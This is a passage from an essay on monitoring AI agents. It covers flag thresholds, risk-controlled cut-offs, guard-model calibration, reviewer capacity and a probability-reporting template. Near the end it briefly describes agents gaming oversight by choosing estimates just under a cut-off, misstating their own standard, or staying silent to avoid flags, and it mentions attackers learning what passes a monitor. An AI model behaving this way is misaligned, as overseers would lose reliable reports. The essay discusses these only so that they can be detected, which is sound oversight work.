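| Ask a colleague | 2% | Intervene | Intervene |
| Make a full backup | 15% | Let it run | Intervene |

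If the overseer can ask a colleague, the threshold doesn't matter. Every flag justifies the 12 minutes and no unflagged command from either agent does, so measuring the threshold would waste money.

The threshold does matter for the backup. An overseer who knows nothing about it should ignore the flags, since the chance of harm after one flag is only 8 per cent. But if the agent is lenient, ignoring a flag loses 1.6 hours on average (31 per cent of ten hours, minus the 90 minutes). If the two thresholds are equally likely, knowing the right one would save about 2.6 hours per 100 commands. At that rate, a reference set that takes a working day to label would save as much time as it took after about 300 commands. The overseer should first count the flags in the log, though, because the count may be enough to identify the threshold without any labelling.

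The threshold also matters for very quick interventions. A three-minute check has a ratio of 0.5 per cent, so it is worth doing on the lenient agent's unflagged commands, which have a 1.0 per cent chance of harm, but not on the strict agent's, which have a 0.2 per cent chance.

### Choosing the cut-off from scores

Some systems give a score as well as a flag, and then the overseer can ignore the system's own threshold and set another. If r is the ratio K/L and b is the base rate, the cheapest criterion under the bell-curve model is

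c = (1/d′) × ln[ r/(1 − r) × (1 − b)/b ]

At a ratio of 2 per cent, the same as the base rate, c is 0. At 15 per cent it is +1.08.

A score also lets an overseer distinguish a command that only just crosses the strict threshold from one with strong evidence against it, which a flag alone doesn't. The 6 per cent chance of harm after a strict flag is an average over all flagged commands. A command that only just crosses the threshold has a 0.75 per cent chance of harm, which is too low to justify even the 12-minute check.

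Costs are often hard to state, and an organisation may find it easier to say how many false alarms it can tolerate. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called risk control to convert that limit into a cut-off, λ. The monitor receives a safety score from a separate model after each step of an answer and raises an alarm the first time the score falls below λ, so a higher λ makes the monitor stricter.

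To choose λ, the overseer needs n safe cases with known answers. For each possible λ, k is the number of these cases that would set off an alarm. If the tolerable false-alarm rate is ε, the overseer picks the largest λ for which

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε

With a limit of 5 per cent, a cut-off passes the test if it causes no more than four false alarms in a sample of 100 safe cases. With fewer than 19 safe cases, even a cut-off that causes no false alarms fails.

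The rule guarantees that the false-alarm rate is within the limit on average over all the samples the overseer might have drawn, but an unlucky sample could still give a cut-off that exceeds it. A stricter version requires an upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate to be within the limit. If the overseer accepts a 5 per cent chance of an unlucky sample, the stricter version allows no false alarms among 100 safe cases. Among 1,000 safe cases it allows about 35, compared with 49 under the original rule, so the false-alarm rates the two versions allow are closer in larger samples.

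Suppose the overseer of the shell-command agent has scores and sets the false-alarm limit at 5 per cent. If the cut-off meets that limit exactly, c is about +0.64, the agent flags 64 per cent of harmful commands, and a flagged command has a 21 per cent chance of being harmful. The overseer could use the same method to limit missed cases instead. Missing only 10 per cent of harmful commands would mean flagging 24 per cent of safe ones, and a flagged command would then have about a 7 per cent chance of being harmful. Meeting both limits would require a more informative score.

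In experiments on mathematical solutions and harmful conversations, Schirmer and colleagues found that both versions kept false alarms within the chosen limit and raised alarms earlier than a more complicated statistical method. How many harmful or wrong answers they caught depended on the score. The monitor caught almost all the harmful answers on a dataset the scoring model had been specially trained for, but fewer than 80 per cent on red-team conversations scored by Llama Guard. On one small model's mathematical solutions, with a false-alarm limit of around 30 per cent, it caught over 90 per cent of wrong solutions using the scoring model, but about 50 per cent using the answering model's own word probabilities.

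The guarantee can hold even when the score is poor. A monitor with random scores could also keep false alarms to 5 per cent, but it would catch only about 5 per cent of the harm. The guarantee does require the labelled cases and the cases in use to be exchangeable, meaning roughly that they come from the same source in the same mix. This condition fails if users start a new kind of project, or if attackers learn what gets past the monitor.

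When harmful commands are rare, checking for false alarms takes far fewer labels than checking for misses. If 2 per cent of commands are harmful, a random sample of 100 includes about 98 safe ones. Limiting missed cases to 5 per cent requires at least 19 labelled harmful commands, which would mean labelling about 950 commands in total.

### Scores with no middle

Setting a cut-off can be very difficult with reasoning models. Na examined a 3-billion-parameter guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The model gave 99.8 per cent of its verdicts a probability of zero or one. When false alarms were limited to 1 per cent, it kept only about a tenth of its recall (hit rate).

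A cut-off can't separate cases with the same score. If 5 per cent of safe cases and 85 per cent of harmful ones all score exactly 1, the overseer can flag all of them or none. No cut-off between 0 and 1 would bring the false alarms down to 1 per cent.

Running such a guard several times and using the share of "unsafe" verdicts as a score probably wouldn't help much here, because regenerating the reasoning changed only 2.5 per cent of the guard's verdicts on text and 7.8 per cent on images.

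Na tested only one reasoning guard and compared it with Na's own model, which gives a verdict without reasoning first. The scores from Na's model were spread out and fairly well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 4.3 per cent. Other reasoning guards may behave differently, and an overseer can check by plotting a few hundred of a guard's scores before relying on a cut-off.

### Cut-offs that miss their target

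Even with well-spread scores, a cut-off chosen on one set of cases can fail on another. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) used seven models that judge images and text. For each of three ways of scoring, they chose cut-offs to keep false alarms to 5 per cent on the training part of one benchmark, then applied them to its test part and to a second benchmark. The three scores were the average over 15 wordings of the prompt, the score from the wording with the best probabilities, and the score from the wording that caught the most harm within the false-alarm limit.

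| Score | False alarms, same benchmark | False alarms, second benchmark | Harm caught, same benchmark | Harm caught, second benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 wordings | 6.0% | 17.4% | 29.7% | 40.7% |
| Wording with best probabilities | 5.4% | 17.4% | 17.2% | 28.9% |
| Wording that caught most harm | 5.9% | 16.2% | 30.7% | 35.6% |

The training part contained about 4,800 safe cases, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the misses. Calibration didn't solve the problem either. Although it can make a score a better estimate of probability, cut-offs on calibrated scores gave false-alarm rates of 17.4 and 19.5 per cent on the second benchmark, three or four times the intended rate.

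For the bottom row of the table, if 2 per cent of cases were harmful, a flag would mean about a 10 per cent chance of harm on cases like those in the first benchmark and about 4 per cent on cases like those in the second. An overseer who assumed 10 per cent for both would intervene too often on the second kind.

Changing the prompt can also make a cut-off unreliable. Across the 15 wordings, the standard deviation of a single input's score averaged 0.16 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the model and benchmark. The overseer should therefore choose the cut-off using the final wording and recent cases from the system's own work, then check on a sample of safe cases that the false-alarm rate is still acceptable.

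### When people have to review the flags

So far, the cost rule has treated the human reviewer as reliable. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, questions this in a study of 125 actions a coding agent might take, such as installing a package or deleting a folder. Turan deliberately included many hard cases, and labelled 42 actions as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block.

The study's reviewers were a language model playing three roles: cautious, pragmatic and strict about compliance. They agreed only moderately about what is risky, with a reported Fleiss' kappa (the version for three or more raters) of 0.52. In the pragmatic role, the model called 87 actions safe, and in the cautious role, 45. The roles were meant to differ in their tolerance for risk, so some disagreement was built in, and the kappa doesn't show how much human reviewers would disagree.

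Turan also looked for the policy that used a language model's risk scores on these actions with the lowest total penalty. The penalty was 50 for letting an action run when it should be blocked, and 1 for sending any action to a human. By the rule above, an action is worth sending once the chance that it should be blocked exceeds 2 per cent. The policy with the lowest penalty sent almost everything to a human.

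The mix of actions partly explains this. About a quarter of them should have been blocked, so the lack of a flag would have to cut the odds of danger about 16-fold to justify letting an action run. In the shell-command example, the lack of a flag from the strict agent cuts the odds only about tenfold. On Turan's set, that agent too would have to send everything to a human, but with a base rate of 2 per cent it could let most commands run.

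Sending everything to a human assumes that the human keeps paying attention. Turan simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes until the number of reviews exceeds the reviewer's capacity. After that, reliability falls by 2 percentage points with each review until it reaches 20 per cent.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all are sent |
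|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each row, the reviewer stops more dangerous actions when the system sends fewer actions. No people took part, and the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, as Turan acknowledges. The formula also gives the reviewer no chance to rest. The numbers could be quite different for real reviewers.

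Under the same formula, the better threshold for the shell-command agent depends on how many commands there are a day. Suppose one colleague reviews all the flags, has a capacity of 25 reviews and recovers overnight. At 200 commands a day, the strict agent sends 64 flags, and the agent and colleague together stop about 71 per cent of harmful commands. With the lenient agent, which sends six or seven flags, they stop 50 per cent. At 500 commands a day, the strict agent sends 160 flags, which soon exhaust the colleague, and the share stopped falls to about 39 per cent. The lenient agent sends 16, and the share stays at 50 per cent.

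## Writing a convention so that reports state their thresholds

Readers would have to guess much less if each report gave the probability it was based on and the cut-off it applied. US intelligence agencies have been trying since the 1950s, with mixed success, to get human analysts to do something similar, and their experience is a useful guide to what a convention for AI systems should contain.

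### Scales for human experts

In March 1951, an official US estimate that Sherman Kent had helped to write called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". In his 1964 article *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls that the chairman of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the chairman had understood something much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what odds they had meant, and their figures ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

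Kent and a colleague responded with a table. They first listed eleven phrases and attached a number to each, but decided that the distinctions were finer than their evidence could support. They then started from the numbers and used only five grades:

| Phrase | Chance |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
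| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

The table, read literally, has no phrase for a 15 per cent chance, which falls between the bottom two rows. Kent reserved "possible" for events that might happen but whose odds nobody could estimate, and he banned modifiers such as "serious" before it.

The current US standard is *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. It defines seven probability bands, from "almost no chance" (1 to 5 per cent) to "almost certain" (95 to 99 per cent). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has its own likelihood terms, which a Canadian climate assessment adopted. *Confidence levels and likelihood statements used in this report*, on changingclimate.ca, gives the range for "likely".

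| Convention | Meaning of "likely" |
|---|---|
| Kent, who treats it as a synonym of "probable" | About 63–87% |
| ODNI | 55–80% |
| IPCC | Over 66%, up to 100% |

A 60 per cent chance is "likely" to a US intelligence analyst but not to a climate scientist using the IPCC's scale. At 97 per cent, the climate scientist could still say "likely", because the IPCC's term sets only a minimum probability, while the analyst would have to say "almost certain". The IPCC also deliberately leaves the boundaries between its categories fuzzy. Telling an AI system to use "likely" in the standard sense would leave its meaning open unless the instruction also named the standard.

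Seven bands may be more than people can use. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief proposes four, because four categories are easier to weigh than seven. That argument is reasonable for human analysts but matters less for an AI system, since software can look up the band once the system has given a number.

### Likelihood and confidence

ODNI forbids analysts from putting a likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence. Likelihood describes the event, and confidence describes the basis for the judgement, such as the quality and quantity of the sources. The IPCC's *AR5 Uncertainty Guidance Note* (2010) also treats confidence in a finding as separate from likelihood, and bases it on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence.

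Two estimates of 50 per cent can rest on very different amounts of evidence. A fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, and nothing anyone could look up beforehand would change that. An agent might also put the chance that a database has a backup at 50 per cent simply because it hasn't checked, when one query would move the estimate close to 0 or 100. An overseer who knows that the agent hasn't checked will run the query before deciding anything.

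A paper from the National Intelligence University, written in 2019 and released in 2024, gives the history of the rule. Senior readers had complained that assessments mixing the two ideas confused them. In 2013, Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, told those who wrote the most senior products to state the two separately, and the 2015 directive extended the rule.

According to the paper, agencies still defined confidence differently, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" for most products. Likelihood and confidence are also never fully independent, because the same facts feed into both. One of the paper's examples is a low-confidence judgement that one fictional country will "almost certainly" invade another. The paper calls this nonsensical, presumably because evidence too weak for confidence is also too weak for near certainty.

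In AI reports, a range and a list of evidence would serve the same purpose as the confidence level without adding another word to define. A report would give 50 per cent for the coin and perhaps 5 to 95 per cent for the unchecked database.

### Why a published table is not enough

A table only helps readers who know it and consult it. In the Illinois survey of probability words, whose participants weren't using ODNI's table, the middle half of answers for "unlikely" ran from 10 to 30 per cent. ODNI's band for the same word runs from 20 to 45 per cent. Most people who read a warning aren't using the table either, so an analyst who correctly writes "unlikely" for a 40 per cent chance will lead most ordinary readers to think the chance is much smaller.

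People agree more on the meaning of some probability words than others. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, surveyed the use of these words in intelligence and found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement elsewhere. Negative words seem to be a particular problem. According to Petridis and colleagues, Wintle and colleagues tested a large sample of the general public and found that people's readings of negative expressions were less consistent with official guidelines. Kent saw a similar risk and added a note to his table reminding readers that an "unlikely" event still has about one chance in four of happening.

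An agent usually reassures users with negative phrases such as "data loss is unlikely". People interpret these phrases least consistently, yet rely on them to decide that they needn't check. A convention for AI reports should require each sentence about a risk to give the chance of harm as a figure, such as "a 4 per cent chance of losing data".

Kent also had trouble getting writers to follow the table. Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought it gave language a false precision, and others laughed at it. He gave up on printing it in the back of every estimate. He also asked who would tell the head of the CIA that a phrase the director had just added to a draft wasn't allowed. Software can enforce a convention on an AI system much more easily, by rejecting any report with a missing field, but this only works if the software also holds the action until the report is complete.

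### Why probability and severity should stay separate

Many organisations combine probability and severity in a risk matrix, a grid that assigns a grade to each pair of bands. Here is an invented one for commands that could destroy work:

| | Loss under 1 day | Loss of 1–10 days | Loss over 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance over 50% | Medium | High | High |
| Chance of 10–50% | Low | Medium | High |
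| Chance under 10% | Low | Low | Medium |

The grades can rank commands in the wrong order, even though a grade never falls as the chance or the loss increases.

| Command | Chance of loss | Size of loss | Grade | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1.5 days | High | 0.9 days |
| B | 40% | 9 days | Medium | 3.6 days |
| C | 5% | 200 days | Medium | 10 days |

Command A gets the highest grade but has the smallest expected loss. Command C gets a lower grade, even though its expected loss is eleven times as large. The grid doesn't record where each command falls within its band, and the bands are wide. The "medium" in the centre square covers expected losses from 0.1 to 5 days. The errors are worst when large losses are rare and small ones are common, which is probably the usual pattern for an agent that mostly does routine work and occasionally works on a production system.

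Finer bands would reduce the errors but not remove them. If the agent has already estimated the two quantities, the report can give both, and a reader who wants a grade can add one. Expected loss isn't the only reasonable way to rank commands. An organisation may want to treat a 200-day loss as more than 200 times as bad as a one-day loss, which it can only do if the report gives the figures separately.

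### What the Judge Card reports

Weng and colleagues propose the Judge Card, the best-developed convention for judges in the research covered here. It describes the judge rather than any single verdict. It includes most of the details recommended earlier for a verdict's record, along with the test cases, the temperature, the strict and lenient variants of the policy, and the judge's results on the policy-rewording tests.

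The card sums up these tests in a Policy Invariance Score (PIS):

PIS = max(0, 1 − 5 × [0.4E + 0.3(1 − R) + 0.3U])

E is the share of verdicts that equivalent rewrites change, in excess of jitter, with negative values counted as zero. R is the share of strict-to-lenient changes that go in the expected direction, from "unsafe" to "safe". U is the share of all observed changes that are "unreasonable" reversals on clear cases. For GPT-5.4-mini, E is 0.011, R is 0.992 and U is 0.18. The bracketed term is 0.061, so the score is 0.70.

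Weng and colleagues call a score of at least 0.8 robust, 0.6 to 0.8 moderate, 0.4 to 0.6 fragile, and anything lower unreliable. The table includes the scores from their later rerun and their second policy.

| Judge | First test | Same policy, later | Second policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
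| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.03–0.41 | 0.14–0.43 | 0.45–0.65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.54 | – | – |

*Gemini has a range because some of its answers were unreadable. The low end counts each of those as a changed verdict.*

No judge reached "robust". DeepSeek went from "unreliable" to the highest score in the table's last column when the policy changed.

The single score is the least useful part of the card, mainly because of U. Suppose one judge changes only ten verdicts, five of them unreasonably. Its U is 50 per cent, and its score can't exceed 0.25. A second judge changes 200 verdicts, 20 of them unreasonably. Its U is 10 per cent, which lowers its score by only 0.15, although it made four times as many unreasonable changes. Weng and colleagues say that the weights reflect their own priorities, and they chose the multiplier of 5 so that the worst result they observed would land near zero. They publish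 the components separately, and an overseer should read those.

The card also doesn't locate the threshold. DeepSeek changed more than twice as many verdicts as Claude Haiku between the strict and lenient policies, yet both have a perfect R of 1.00, because R records only the direction of the changes. The card lists how often verdicts change, but it has no field for the hit rate or the false-alarm rate. A developer who adopts it should measure both on a reference set under the policy in use, calculate c and d′ from them, and add all four to the card.

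### Training a model to use a fixed table

A developer can also train a system to follow a published table. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, did this with three open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. For each of 5,654 trivia questions, they drew ten answers from a model. For each answer, they calculated the share of the model's other answers that didn't contradict it, and looked that share up in a table of nine phrases. An answer consistent with 60 per cent of the others was given the phrase "It is likely that...". They then trained the model on its own answers with the phrases added.

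They scored the result by comparing how decisive each answer sounded with how consistently the model gave it. A score of 1 means the two always match, and 0.5 means they are unrelated.

| Model | Before training | When asked to express uncertainty | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

Asking the models to express uncertainty barely helped, while training helped a lot. For the largest model, the improvement carried over to two other sets of questions, with scores of 0.76 and 0.77. Its accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points, depending on the set. A second table with different phrases worked equally well (0.80), as did a version that predicted a number instead of a phrase (0.81), so a developer could choose a table that suits the readers.

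The method sets its cut-offs by how often the model gives the same answer. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times out of ten will learn to call it certain, as Eikema and colleagues acknowledge, so someone still has to check how often the answers marked "likely" are right. Consistency would be an even poorer guide to risk, because a reviewer that calls a command unsafe in every run may be detecting only a small risk each time.

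Their table is also wrong for safety reports. It defines "likely" as 55 to 70 per cent, so only chances between 66 and 70 per cent would count as "likely" under all four conventions. More seriously, it calls chances up to 10 per cent "impossible" and those above 90 per cent "certain". After training, the largest model attached "impossible" or "almost impossible" to more than half of its own answers on the main test. That is merely odd for trivia, but in the earlier shell-command example, asking a colleague was worthwhile once the chance of harm passed 2 per cent, and an agent using this table would describe that chance as impossible. Safety reports should use a table with most of its divisions below 10 per cent, or no probability words at all.

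### A report template

The form below applies these lessons to single verdicts. Its last field comes from ODNI, which asks analysts in its directive to identify indicators that would change their judgements.

| Field | What goes in it | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Harm considered | One specific event, with whatever it would affect | The system |
| Probability range | The chance of that event if the action goes ahead | The system |
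| Severity | The size of the loss, in hours, money or people affected | The system |
| Evidence | What the system checked, and what it couldn't check | The system, with links to the log |
| Policy version | The exact policy text, model version and date | Software |
| Cut-off applied | The level at which the policy requires a flag | Software |
| What would change the verdict | A fact or step that would move the case across the cut-off | The system |

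Software should fill in the policy version and the cut-off, because a system's account of its own standard is unreliable and training may even reward the system for misstating it. If the policy gives no numerical cut-off, the software should note this in the field and enter the threshold measured on the latest reference set instead.

Suppose a coding agent writes, "Careful, deleting these branches is risky." In the new form, the warning could read:

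| Field | Report |
|---|---|
| Harm considered | Permanent loss of work that exists only on the branches to be deleted |
| Probability range | 5–20% |
| Severity | About 20 hours of one engineer's work |
| Evidence | Eleven of the 14 branches are fully merged. Three are not, and one of those changed two days ago. The agent could not check for copies on colleagues' machines. |
| Policy version | Command policy 3.2, 1 October 2026, with the reviewer's model version |
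| Cut-off applied | Flag if the expected loss exceeds 0.5 hours |
| What would change the verdict | A backup of the three unmerged branches, which would bring the chance of loss below 1% |

The expected loss is between 1 hour (5 per cent of 20) and 4 hours (20 per cent of 20). Both figures are above the cut-off, so the flag doesn't depend on where in the range the true chance lies. With a backup, the expected loss would be below 0.2 hours and the agent could go ahead. If the policy's cut-off were 2 hours, which is inside the range, the report should call the case borderline, and the obvious next step would be to ask the engineers about copies.

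ODNI calls a 5 to 20 per cent chance "very unlikely", so the same deletion could be risky under the company's policy and very unlikely to do harm. A reader who received only one of those phrases would miss either the policy classification or the likelihood of harm.

Few people will read seven fields for every command, so the log can show one line ("Flag: 5–20% chance of losing about 20 hours' work; limit 0.5 hours expected; policy 3.2") and link to the rest. An action with several possible harms needs a row for each serious one, since a single row could list a minor loss of data and omit a leaked password. The system can use the same form to report that an answer is uncertain, with an error in the answer as the harm and the required confidence as the cut-off.

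Unflagged actions should also get the full form, at least in a random sample. Otherwise an overseer can't tell whether the agent considered a harm and dismissed it or never thought of it.

### Testing the numbers and the fields

The word "risky" is no better founded than a figure like 5 to 20 per cent, and it hides how rough the agent's guess is, as "serious possibility" did in 1951. The figure may well be a guess too, and the "poets" would object that it claims a precision the agent doesn't have, but the overseer can check it, unlike the word. If the agent gives this range for 200 actions, between about 10 and 40 of them should turn out to threaten real losses. A flag often stops the action, so the overseer may have to find out which ones did by running the commands on a copy of the system or by asking engineers whether the work existed elsewhere.

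Very small probabilities are harder to check. If 100 actions cause no losses, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, and it takes about 300 loss-free actions to support a claim of "under 1 per cent". Until an agent has that record, it should report a wider range. A quicker first test is to run the same case several times. If the ranges hardly overlap, they are too narrow.

A harder problem is that the agent may decide on a verdict first and then choose numbers to fit it. If software calculates the verdict from the fields, the numbers are certain to be used, but an agent trying to finish its task could still choose ones that stay under the cut-off. The overseer can look for a cluster of estimates just below it. For example, if the cut-off is an expected loss of 0.5 hours, and 60 reports give a figure between 0.4 and 0.5 while only five give one between 0.5 and 0.6, the agent is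 probably aiming to stay under the cut-off. Hiding the cut-off from the agent makes this harder, and comparing its estimates with the cut-off hidden and shown would reveal whether knowing it affects them.

The overseer can test the last field directly. In the example, the overseer would make the backup and submit the edited case in a fresh conversation. The probability should fall below 1 per cent, and the severity should stay at 20 hours. As a control, the overseer can change something irrelevant, such as the branches' names, which should leave both figures about the same. Models are poor at naming the smallest change that would flip their own decisions, so some of these tests will fail even when the agent is trying to answer honestly. If a test fails for any reason, the overseer shouldn't rely on the field.

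The form could also change the threshold it is meant to report. If each flag requires filling in seven fields, an agent trained to work quickly has a reason to stay silent. It also has a reason to stay silent if managers count flags as interruptions and the developer trains against them. The overseer should run the reference set before and after introducing the form, and again after any change to how the agent is rewarded. If c has risen and d′ hasn't changed, the agent has become more lenient but can still tell which cases need a flag as well as before.

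A penalty could lower the agent's stated probabilities without changing the number of flags. The ladder of cases with known chances of loss would show this. If the agent reported 10 per cent last month for cases with a 10 per cent chance of loss and now reports 4 per cent for them, its figures have shifted, even if its verdicts are the same. Like the reference set, these cases must stay out of training.
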